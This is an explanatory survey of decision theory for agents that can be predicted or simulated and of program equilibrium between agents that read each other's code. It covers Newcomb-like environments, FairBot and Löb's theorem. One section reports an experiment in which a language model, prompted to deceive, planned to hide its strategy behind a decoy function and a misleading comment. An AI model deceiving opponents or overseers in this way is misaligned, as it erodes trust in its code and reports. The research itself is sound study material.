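In the "Tempting Button" environment, a button is present in a quarter of the rounds. When it is there, pressing it earns 1 point and not pressing it loses 1. When it isn't, the environment runs a copy of the agent to check whether the agent would have pressed the button, and the agent loses 1 point if so and gains 1 if not. An agent that always presses loses half a point per round on average, and one that never presses gains half a point.

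Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Agent | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| PPO | −0.24 |

An agent that tossed a coin whenever it saw a button would have averaged 0. This environment is close to an NDP, because the hypothetical history differs from the real one only in its last observation. The learners fail for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem: whenever they see a button, pressing it earns 2 points more than not pressing it.

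Alexander and colleagues argue that doing well across many such environments requires self-reflection, which means basing actions on one's own hypothetical behaviour. They also propose a simple modification called a reality check, in which the agent checks whether the actions in its history match what it would have done. If not, it repeats its first action forever. This never changes its behaviour in a real history, but it makes its hypothetical behaviour easy to predict. In tests that combined a pole-balancing task with penalties based on hypothetical behaviour, the check clearly improved the scores of DQN and PPO. Many of the scenarios in those tests were impossible for the agent, so the check may not help with the Tempting Button, where an agent can reach the hypothetical situation without ever departing from its own policy.

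Alexander and Pedersen suggest using this kind of environment in video games. During training, a guard would lose points for acting differently around a "pseudo-visible" player than it would if the player were invisible. It would learn to ignore the player most of the time, but might accept the penalty to protect a treasure.

Simulating an agent in this way works only if the copy behaves like the original. Alexander and colleagues therefore require identically trained copies to act identically within a single run of the program. For example, all copies can draw on the same list of random numbers. The environment could then predict the agent's random choices, so randomising would no longer conceal anything.

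### Is two-boxing a mistake?

Causal decision theorists evaluate an action by what it would cause. The contents of the opaque box are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains. On this view, a learner that ends up two-boxing has correctly estimated the effects of its actions. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an action by what the agent should expect, given that it takes that action. The agent should expect $1,000,000 given that it one-boxes and $1,000 given that it two-boxes.

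In an NDP, causal and evidential decision theory can favor the same choice. An agent that chooses its policy before the predictor reads it causes the prediction, so causal reasoning also favors a policy of one-boxing. An agent that already knows its policy learns nothing more about the box from the action it draws. If it knows that p is 0.9, the box is full with probability 0.9 whichever action it draws, so an evidential theorist should also prefer the extra $1,000. The evidential argument for one-boxing works if the agent is unsure of its policy and treats its action as evidence about it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to evaluate the policy or the action, and when. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers also disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable.

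Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether causal reasoning can support the best policy at the moment of action. They start from an existing argument that an agent facing the boxes may itself be a simulation run by the predictor. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it isn't. With even odds, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

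Cooper and colleagues model a less reliable predictor, one that is right 75% of the time, as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then give a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being a simulation. The agent should one-box here in either case, because one-boxing is better for any probability above 1/1001.

To cover other cases, Cooper and colleagues divide the environment into "dependants", whose policies depend on the agent's. If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant j follows Fⱼ(π₀), where Fⱼ is its dependence function. For an exact copy, Fⱼ(π₀) = π₀. The 75% accurate predictor fills the box with probability ¼ + ½p.

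Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea earns 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she simulated Dorothea three times before each decision and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

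An agent that reasons causally with these beliefs would accept three policies: always defecting, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best policy to choose in advance and earns about 2.19 points. Always defecting earns 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 earns 1.68, the least of any policy.

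Cooper and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. They set the agent's probability of being each dependant according to how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. An agent that reasons causally then accepts exactly those policies that, to a first approximation, no small shift towards any action would improve. The policy that is best in advance is always among them, but so are some bad ones, as the twins example shows. The agent can therefore justify the best policy, but this approach gives it no reason to choose that policy over the others.

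The approach can fail if a dependant responds discontinuously. Suppose a predictor fills the box whenever the agent one-boxes with a probability of at least one half. The best policy is to one-box exactly half the time, which earns $1,000,500 on average. But the prediction jumps at that point, so it has no rate of change from which to calculate the agent's probability of being the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some discontinuous problem, the best policy can't be justified by causal reasoning under any reasonable assignment of such probabilities. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in situations that can't occur.

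A causal theorist could also object to how Cooper and colleagues define the best policy to choose in advance. They calculate a policy's value by conditioning on it, which is an evidential method. They acknowledge this and give the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's genes. Committing to one-box at any time after birth would not affect the prediction, so a causal theorist would two-box even when choosing in advance.

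### Comparing whole policies

An agent can avoid the learners' problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that can't describe their whole environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and judge a policy by its worst result under any of those hypotheses.

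The agent considers a finite list of policies, including randomised ones. It calculates each policy's expected reward under every remaining hypothesis and takes the lowest as that policy's score. It then follows the policy with the highest score and updates its hypotheses after each observation. A hider that reasoned like this, with no idea which of two places the seeker would search, would give a policy of hiding in the first place with probability x the score min(x, 1 − x). It would therefore choose the fair coin, as it would against a seeker who had read its policy.

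Newcomb's problem needs more than pessimism. If the agent treated the box as simply full or empty, the worst case would always be an empty box and the agent would two-box. Aryal and colleagues therefore let the hypotheses depend on the policy. In their version, the boxes contain 10 and 1. A predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the policy earns

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

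This increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below 0.55. In simulations, the agent consistently chose the better policy in both cases. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour in the coordination game and both versions of Death in Damascus.

These results are a limited test, since the agent received the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. It had nothing to learn and no unknowns for worst-case reasoning to guard against. The agent succeeded because it compared policies, and any method that calculated their expected rewards correctly would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues say that evidential decision theory also one-boxes but for the wrong reason, because it misrepresents what causes what. The simulations can't support that criticism, since both methods choose the same action. The criticism depends on other cases, such as those in which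 an action is a symptom of a disease but doesn't cause it.

Worst-case reasoning did make a difference in separate tests without a predictor. In one, the agent chose repeatedly between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually earned more points could also lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered such a loss in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% suffered one in 65% of runs, but one with the correct figure performed exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the odds.

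The implementation handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparing policies also becomes harder as problems grow, because 20 states with two actions each allow more than a million deterministic policies. Bell and colleagues mention a possible alternative, training a function to predict a policy's expected reward from the policy itself. They leave open how practical this would be, though in principle it avoids the failures of learners that value actions separately.

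## What outcomes become possible when agents can read each other's code?

In an NDP, one agent chooses and the environment's responses are fixed. If two agents read each other's code, each agent's responses are part of what its designer chose, so the question is which pairs of choices are stable together. In a program game based on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, many outcomes are stable, including mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and some very unequal divisions of the payoffs.

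### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program to play an ordinary game, the base game, without seeing what the others submit. The programs read one another's code, and each outputs a move or probabilities for the moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player could earn more on average by changing only their own program.

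*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term in its title, building on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program can serve both as instructions for a computer and as a file that other programs can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers share a computer, and each decides whether to let the public use some of their private disk space. Both would rather both share than neither share, but each would most like to keep their own space private while the other shares.

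Tennenholtz keeps the game well defined by using a language without loops, so every program halts. A player who submits a faulty program receives a lower payoff than any outcome of the base game would give it, and the other players receive more.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against everything else. Such a program needs its own text for the comparison. It can store a template of its code with a gap where the template belongs, then rebuild the full text by copying the template into the gap. It can't quote the whole text directly, because the quotation would have to contain itself. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) reports that Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" if it received its own text and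 "Different Program" otherwise.

If the players can submit only Tennenholtz's version, CliqueBot, or one of the two unconditional programs, the program game looks like this, with A's payoff first:

| | B: always cooperate | B: always defect | B: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A: always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A: CliqueBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

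Against CliqueBot, a copy earns 3 and any other program, including those not in the table, earns at most 1. So two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

In the table, CliqueBot always earns at least as much as unconditional defection, and it earns more against another CliqueBot. It can earn less if the players have more programs to choose from. For example, against a program that defects only when it meets CliqueBot, CliqueBot earns 1 and unconditional defection earns 5.

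Tennenholtz compares this kind of program to the strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games, such as grim trigger. But CliqueBot punishes a change of program in the same round, so it works even if there are no later rounds.

### The payoffs that programs can reach

Tennenholtz's main theorem extends this result to other games and other outcomes. It uses each player's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible to what they do. In symbols, player i's minimax value is

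vᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is a move by player i and σ₋ᵢ gives the other players' move probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can hold A to 1 point by always defecting, and A can secure that much by defecting too, so A's minimax value is 1, and so is B's.

Payoffs are individually rational if every player receives at least its minimax value. Tennenholtz proves that if the players' move probabilities lead to individually rational payoffs, some program equilibrium produces exactly those probabilities. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

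In the proof, all the players submit the same program. Its text lists the move probabilities each player should use if everyone complies and, for each player, the move probabilities the others can use to hold that player to its minimax value. When the program runs, it looks up which player it is acting for and compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. A player who deviates alone therefore earns at most its minimax value.

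In a two-player game, no program equilibrium can give a player less than this value. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player has some mix of moves that earns at least that much on average, whatever the other player does. The player can submit a program that uses this mix and ignores the other program. The other program can read the probabilities, but it can't see which move will be drawn.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, A earns 1 − x + 4y − xy on average and B earns 1 − y + 4x − xy. Here are some examples:

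| A cooperates | B cooperates | A earns | B earns | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Half the time | Half the time | 2.25 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Always | 40% of the time | 1.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Always | 20% of the time | 0.6 | 4.6 | No, because A can secure 1 |

The reachable payoff pairs, with A's payoff listed first, fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). Near the last corner, A always cooperates and B usually defects, but A can't gain by changing its program, because B would then always defect.

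### Commitments that share a coin toss

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a related theorem about commitment devices, which include programs, contracts, advertisements and agents hired to act for someone. Each device chooses a move based on the other player's device, rather than on the move that device makes. This avoids contradictions such as two shops each promising to charge $50 less than the other, which no pair of prices can satisfy. If each shop instead posts a price of $500 and promises to undercut the other's *posted* price by $50, both charge $450.

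Tennenholtz's programs draw their moves independently. This doesn't restrict the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because independent draws can produce every average of the four outcomes. It does restrict them in other games, such as an example from Kalai and colleagues in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. Each earns 2 if both fight and 0 if neither does. If only one fights, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. With independent draws, the highest equal payoff is 3.125 each on average, when each fights with probability 5/8. If they could toss a coin together to decide who fights, they would earn 5 each on average.

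Kalai and colleagues let the players create such a coin toss through their choice of devices. In a simple version, each player has two devices, labelled 0 and 1. If the labels match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If they differ, the players swap roles. Both devices fight if the other player uses any other device. If each player picks its label at random, each fights half the time and earns 5 on average. Choosing a label deliberately doesn't help, because the other player's label is still random, and any device outside the scheme earns at most 2.

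By the theorem, every finite two-player game has a single set of devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any individually rational payoff pair available through coordinated randomising. Kalai and colleagues' devices are deterministic, so any randomising happens when the players choose their devices. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the programs in Tennenholtz's model can themselves randomise when they run.

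Deterministic devices make some punishments harder. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a trendsetter can hold a copier to an average of 2 by choosing randomly between two styles. But if the trendsetter's device already contains the chosen style, the copier's device can read it, match it and earn 3. The hider in the previous section had the same problem with a seeker who could read its random seed. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the trendsetter's device could also punish any device that responds to the chosen style.

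### Too many equilibria and too many texts

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other. If both players submit a program that always defects, each earns 1, and neither can earn more by switching programs, because the other player's program will defect regardless.

The folk theorems also don't determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach. Suppose A submits a program of Tennenholtz's type that would give A 4.2 points and B 1.2, while B submits one with the shares reversed. The texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player earns 1 point. The players still have to agree on how to divide the gains before they submit their programs.

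Even players who agree to cooperate fully must also write exactly the same text. If one names a variable "other" and the other names it "opponent", two otherwise identical CliqueBots defect against each other. If there are m equally natural versions and each player picks one at random, they match with probability 1/m and earn 1 + 2/m points each on average. With ten versions, that is 1.2 points, only 0.2 more than if both always defected.

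According to van der Hoek and colleagues, Howard had already noticed that adding spaces to a program makes it a different type of player. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program could remove spaces and standardise variable names before comparing texts, but it would still reject a program that reached the same decisions by another method.

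A program can accept more than its exact copies, although Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that recognises every program that behaves as it does. Mikio Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises certain similar programs. Other designs depend on how the opponent behaves rather than how its code is written. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent, and Critch and colleagues study programs that search for proofs of what their opponents will do.

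### Is this still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

A sceptic can object that none of this solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the cooperative equilibrium uses programs that the original game doesn't contain. Robinson made a similar objection to Nigel Howard's metagames.

The objection is correct about the original game, but the theorems still hold. Critch and colleagues describe the program game as a higher-level game between the designers. But this higher-level game can be the better model of a real situation. If companies can read each other's bylaws or programs can read each other's code before acting, a model in which nobody can respond to this information leaves out some of the designers' choices.

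Kalai and colleagues add that nobody has to use a commitment device. Their theorem applies to "voluntary" devices, which let each player make any move of the original game without responding to the other player, and without the other player's device detecting which of these moves was chosen. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer and act as in the original game. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the other options and is sometimes better, so both spouses can cooperate by choice.

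This reply works only if the commitments hold. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their moves, but he assumes that someone does. If A could override its program's output after both CliqueBots had returned "cooperate", A would earn 5 by defecting and 3 by complying. B could do the same, so they would be back in the original dilemma. Someone also has to guarantee that the text B reads is the program A runs.

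Critch and colleagues have a different reservation about program equilibrium. It treats designers as if they could foresee how their programs will interact. But programs that reason about each other can surprise their designers even in a single game, so Critch and colleagues argue for studying how such programs behave whether or not their designers are in equilibrium.

### Programs written by language models

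In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can play program games. They first checked how well twelve models could read strategies, using 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. In some versions of the programs, the researchers removed comments and replaced strategy names, or scrambled nearly all the names in the code.

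| Model | Original code | Strategy names replaced | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with step-by-step reasoning | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, with step-by-step reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models didn't depend on familiar names, though they were less accurate on programs that randomise. However, the test covered only one opponent, and a program could have found the answers for deterministic strategies by running the strategies for ten rounds, which is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct labels.

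In the main experiment, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs that played against each other. The games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid that contains a red coin and a blue coin. Each player has its own colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

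Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pair of agents through ten "meta-rounds" and repeated the experiment ten times. In each meta-round, the model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function. From the second meta-round on, the model could first read the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The function also received the opponent's current code as input while it played.

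The prompts gave the agents one of three goals. Payoff maximisers tried only to score as much as possible. Cooperative agents tried to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents had permission to mislead the opponent, including through how they wrote their code.

Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents all generally scored best when paired with a cooperative agent. Cooperative agents earned less against the other two types, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers did best.

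The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first meta-round, when the model had no earlier program to study. They did so much less afterwards, although code inspection is what distinguishes a program game from an ordinary repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves rather than to code. The models still adapted to the programs they had read. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

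In the Coin Game, for example, the model behind one deceptive agent read its opponent's previous program and worked out that the opponent followed a simple rule for chasing coins. It then wrote a program that calculated how the opponent would respond to each possible move under that rule and chose the move with the best result. The model also planned to hide this calculation behind a decoy function and a misleading comment, but the finished program contains neither. The program doesn't read the opponent's current code, so its predictions would have failed if the opponent had changed its rule.

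Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. They describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium requires that no other program could do better. The simulation compares only three types of prompt, so a population that resists the other two types might still lose to a program that none of the prompts produced.

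In the experiment closest to CliqueBot, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write pairs of programs that compared their opponent's code with their own and cooperated if the two were similar enough, even if not identical. The model wrote each program without seeing the other. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

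This suggests that programs can cooperate without agreeing on an exact text, but it doesn't show that they cooperated because they could read each other's code. The prompt also encouraged the model to consider starting with cooperation and suggested tit for tat as a fallback if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that used only the fallback would cooperate in every round. A one-shot game would be a better test because the programs would have no past moves to respond to.

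## How can two agents read each other without an endless regress?

CliqueBot only compares its opponent's source code with its own, so it never has to work out what its opponent will do. It therefore always halts, but it also defects against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. A more tolerant program would judge its opponent by its behaviour. Suppose a program called Mirror runs its opponent's code to see how the opponent plays against Mirror, then makes the same move. Mirror cooperates with any program that always cooperates and defects against any program that always defects, whatever their code looks like.

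But two Mirrors never choose a move, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Mirror's rule doesn't determine what they should do either, since it is consistent with two outcomes: they both cooperate, or they both defect.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot differs from Mirror by one line. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it does what Mirror does.

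When two FairBots meet, every run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations. The chain is longer than n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so both programs halt with probability 1. The average length is 1/ε runs, counting the real one. With ε = 0.1, that is 10 runs, and about one chain in 200 is longer than 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it does the same, and so on up to the real one. Two FairBots therefore always cooperate, even if they use different values of ε or have very different code.

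An opponent can try to exploit the unconditional line by always defecting. It then meets cooperation with probability ε, so with the payoffs used so far it earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. This exceeds the 3 points for cooperating only if ε is above one half.

A program that defects occasionally is harder to deter. FairBot observes its opponent only in a simulation that uses fresh random numbers, so the opponent may cooperate there and then defect in the actual game. If the opponent defects with a small probability q, it gains an average of about 2q points by defecting while FairBot cooperates. It also loses 3 points whenever it cooperates after defecting in the simulation, an average loss of about 3(1 − ε)q. The loss outweighs the gain only if ε is below one third. The table shows the most that any program can earn against FairBot.

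| ε | Always defecting earns | The best program earns | Its probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if ε is at most one third. At that value they need only three runs each on average.

The same threshold appears in repeated games. Cooper and colleagues, in their work on simulation-based programs, describe FairBot as simulating a repeated game in which it sees only the previous round. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit for tat deters a single defection if the 2 points gained now are worth no more than the 3 points lost in the next round, so the discount factor must be at least two thirds. FairBot's discount factor is 1 − ε, so ε must be at most one third.

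### Three or more players

With three players, FairBot would have to simulate both opponents, and each of them would simulate two more. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, that average exceeds one, so the simulations may never end, and the probability that they do is only ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, a program would halt about one time in nine.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids this problem and is sometimes good enough. In Cooper and colleagues' example of a three-player dilemma, each cooperator gives everyone 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points. It is an equilibrium for all three players to copy a randomly chosen opponent when ε is at most one third. A player doesn't need to know who defected first, because its own defection hurts both of the others.

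In other games, players have to punish the right player. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or defect by taking 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 points from either of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program decide how deep to go before it simulates anyone. All the programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05. A program works as follows:

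1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Here there are three, so it acts as if three rounds had already happened.
2. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs every player's program, including its own, on the list starting from 0.05. These programs count zero earlier rounds and move at once.
3. For the second round, it runs them on the list starting from 0.9, and for the third on the list starting from 0.4.
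4. It applies a policy, such as grim trigger, to the three rounds of moves and makes its own.

Each simulated program counts fewer rounds than the one running it, so the process always ends once a number below ε appears. A simulated program also can't detect whether someone has removed numbers from the front of its list, so it can't limit its good behavior to simulations.

The number of runs multiplies at each level, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the runs are repeats, so if the programs store their results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the policies themselves run quickly.

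These programs support every outcome in the folk theorem that gives each player more than its minimax value, including outcomes that require players to coordinate their random choices. To stop players from using private coin tosses to escape punishment, the programs check whether a simulated program uses one. If it does, they replace its move with a special symbol, and their policies can punish the player responsible.

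### When the players have no shared coin

The result depends on the shared list. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire one, the lawyer imposes a split of 9 each, whatever the third does. If only one pirate does, the lawyer can't stop a defector.

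Pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations another pirate runs. That pirate sees either only defections or none, so it detects the plan with probability at most 3/4 however many simulations it runs. If the other two pirates use separate random numbers, they both detect the plan only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then earns 10.75 on average if they hire lawyers whenever they detect the plan, and about 10.66 if they defect instead. Both are more than the 10 it earns under full cooperation, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

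Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no other program that uses its opponents' code only by running it can solve this problem. Programs that compare texts can solve it, because they detect any change of program with certainty and can then both hire lawyers. It is still unknown which outcomes simulation can support without shared randomness, except in special cases. For example, almost the whole folk theorem holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

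The number of simulations can matter even when only one player reads the other. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 earns the most by returning $4 three quarters of the time, for an average of $2.25. If player 1 simulates player 2 twice and sends the money only if both simulations return $4, player 2 earns the most by always returning $4, which leaves it $2. Cooper and colleagues use this two-simulation program to support cooperation. It causes no regress because player 2's program never runs player 1's.

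All of this assumes that simulated programs halt. A program that looped forever whenever its opponent's behaviour was unfavourable to it could stop an opponent that simulated it from ever moving. Cooper and colleagues exclude such programs from their general results.

### Simulating the whole game

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device with both agents' code simulates them playing the game while both agents watch. The agents themselves are the rational players, unlike in a program game, so the model covers what an agent should do once others can run copies of it.

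Running a single simulation doesn't change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched the simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect. The simulated agents can predict this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Suppose the device is also available inside the simulation. Each time the agents use it, it runs a simulation with probability p. When it does not run one, the innermost agents move first. The agents one level up see those moves and then make their own, and so on up to the real agents, whose moves alone determine the payoffs. An agent that has just watched three nested simulations might be real or inside a fourth.

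Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, so they cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation is simulated with probability p. If it defects and is real, it earns 5. If it defects and is simulated, the real agents will learn of the defection and defect too, and each will earn 1. Defecting therefore earns 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p on average, which is no better than cooperating if p is at least one half.

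This is the same threshold as for grim trigger in a repeated game with discount factor p. Kovarik and colleagues prove that every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both settings. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last.

Philosophers disagree about how likely an agent is to be a simulation in cases such as the unreliable predictor, because the agent may face the same decision more than once without remembering it. In this game, an agent counts the simulations below it before it chooses, and no two decisions in one run have the same count, so most of the rival methods for calculating that probability give the same answer.

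A game that is equivalent to a repeated game also has the repeated game's bad equilibria. Mutual defection remains stable, and one agent could demand the right to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to avoid outcomes worse than the original game's, because both have to agree to act through agents that the device can simulate. The need for agreement rules out an outcome only if the players can foresee it and can refuse.

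A known maximum number of levels would also undo the cooperation. If the device never ran more than 100 simulations, agents who had seen 100 would know they were real and would defect. Those who had seen 99 would then gain nothing by cooperating, and so on down to the first round.

The model assumes that agents can't distinguish simulations from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objection that a capable agent could expose the simulation by performing a randomly chosen experiment. The assumption is easy to satisfy for a short script whose only input is a list of past moves, but much harder for an agent that can observe its surroundings.

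### A proof that makes itself true

Agents can also try to prove what another program will do without running it. Critch and colleagues study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every text of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too. But if the limit k on proof length is too small, DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates. With k = 10, for example, it defects because no proof that the program cooperates fits into ten characters.

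DUPOC also cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough. This is less obvious, because it will cooperate only if it first finds a proof that it will cooperate. Such a proof might seem to need a proof about the copy, which would need a proof about the original, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% expected the proof search to fail and both programs to defect.

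A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 explains this. □P stands for the statement "P has a proof". Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. Here P is the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. If we ignore the length limit for now, DUPOC's code makes □P → P true, because if P has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates. The proof system can prove this from the code, so Löb's theorem applies and P has a proof.

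The proof of Löb's theorem constructs a self-referential sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P", or in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that it has one, which is □Ψ. Since Ψ amounts to □Ψ → P, the system can combine the two and prove P.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □Ψ → □P.
3. By assumption, it also proves □P → P. Together with step 2, this gives □Ψ → P.
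4. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
5. It can therefore prove □Ψ, and with step 3 it proves P.

No step requires one program to run the other. The self-reference is in a single sentence, so the proof is finite.

A real program also needs the proof to fit within k characters. In 2019, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It works mainly because the proof mentions k, and writing k takes only about log k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues explain that the relevant parts of the proof grow roughly as a power of log k, which eventually becomes much smaller than k. The theorem guarantees that the proof fits once k passes some threshold, but it doesn't give the threshold's value.

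DUPOC cooperates with its copies and with any other program that cooperates with every opponent whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CIMCIC cooperates with its copies and with DUPOC, for large enough k. A probabilistic version cooperates with probability r if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least r. When two such programs with r = 0.9 play each other, both cooperate in at least 80% of games.

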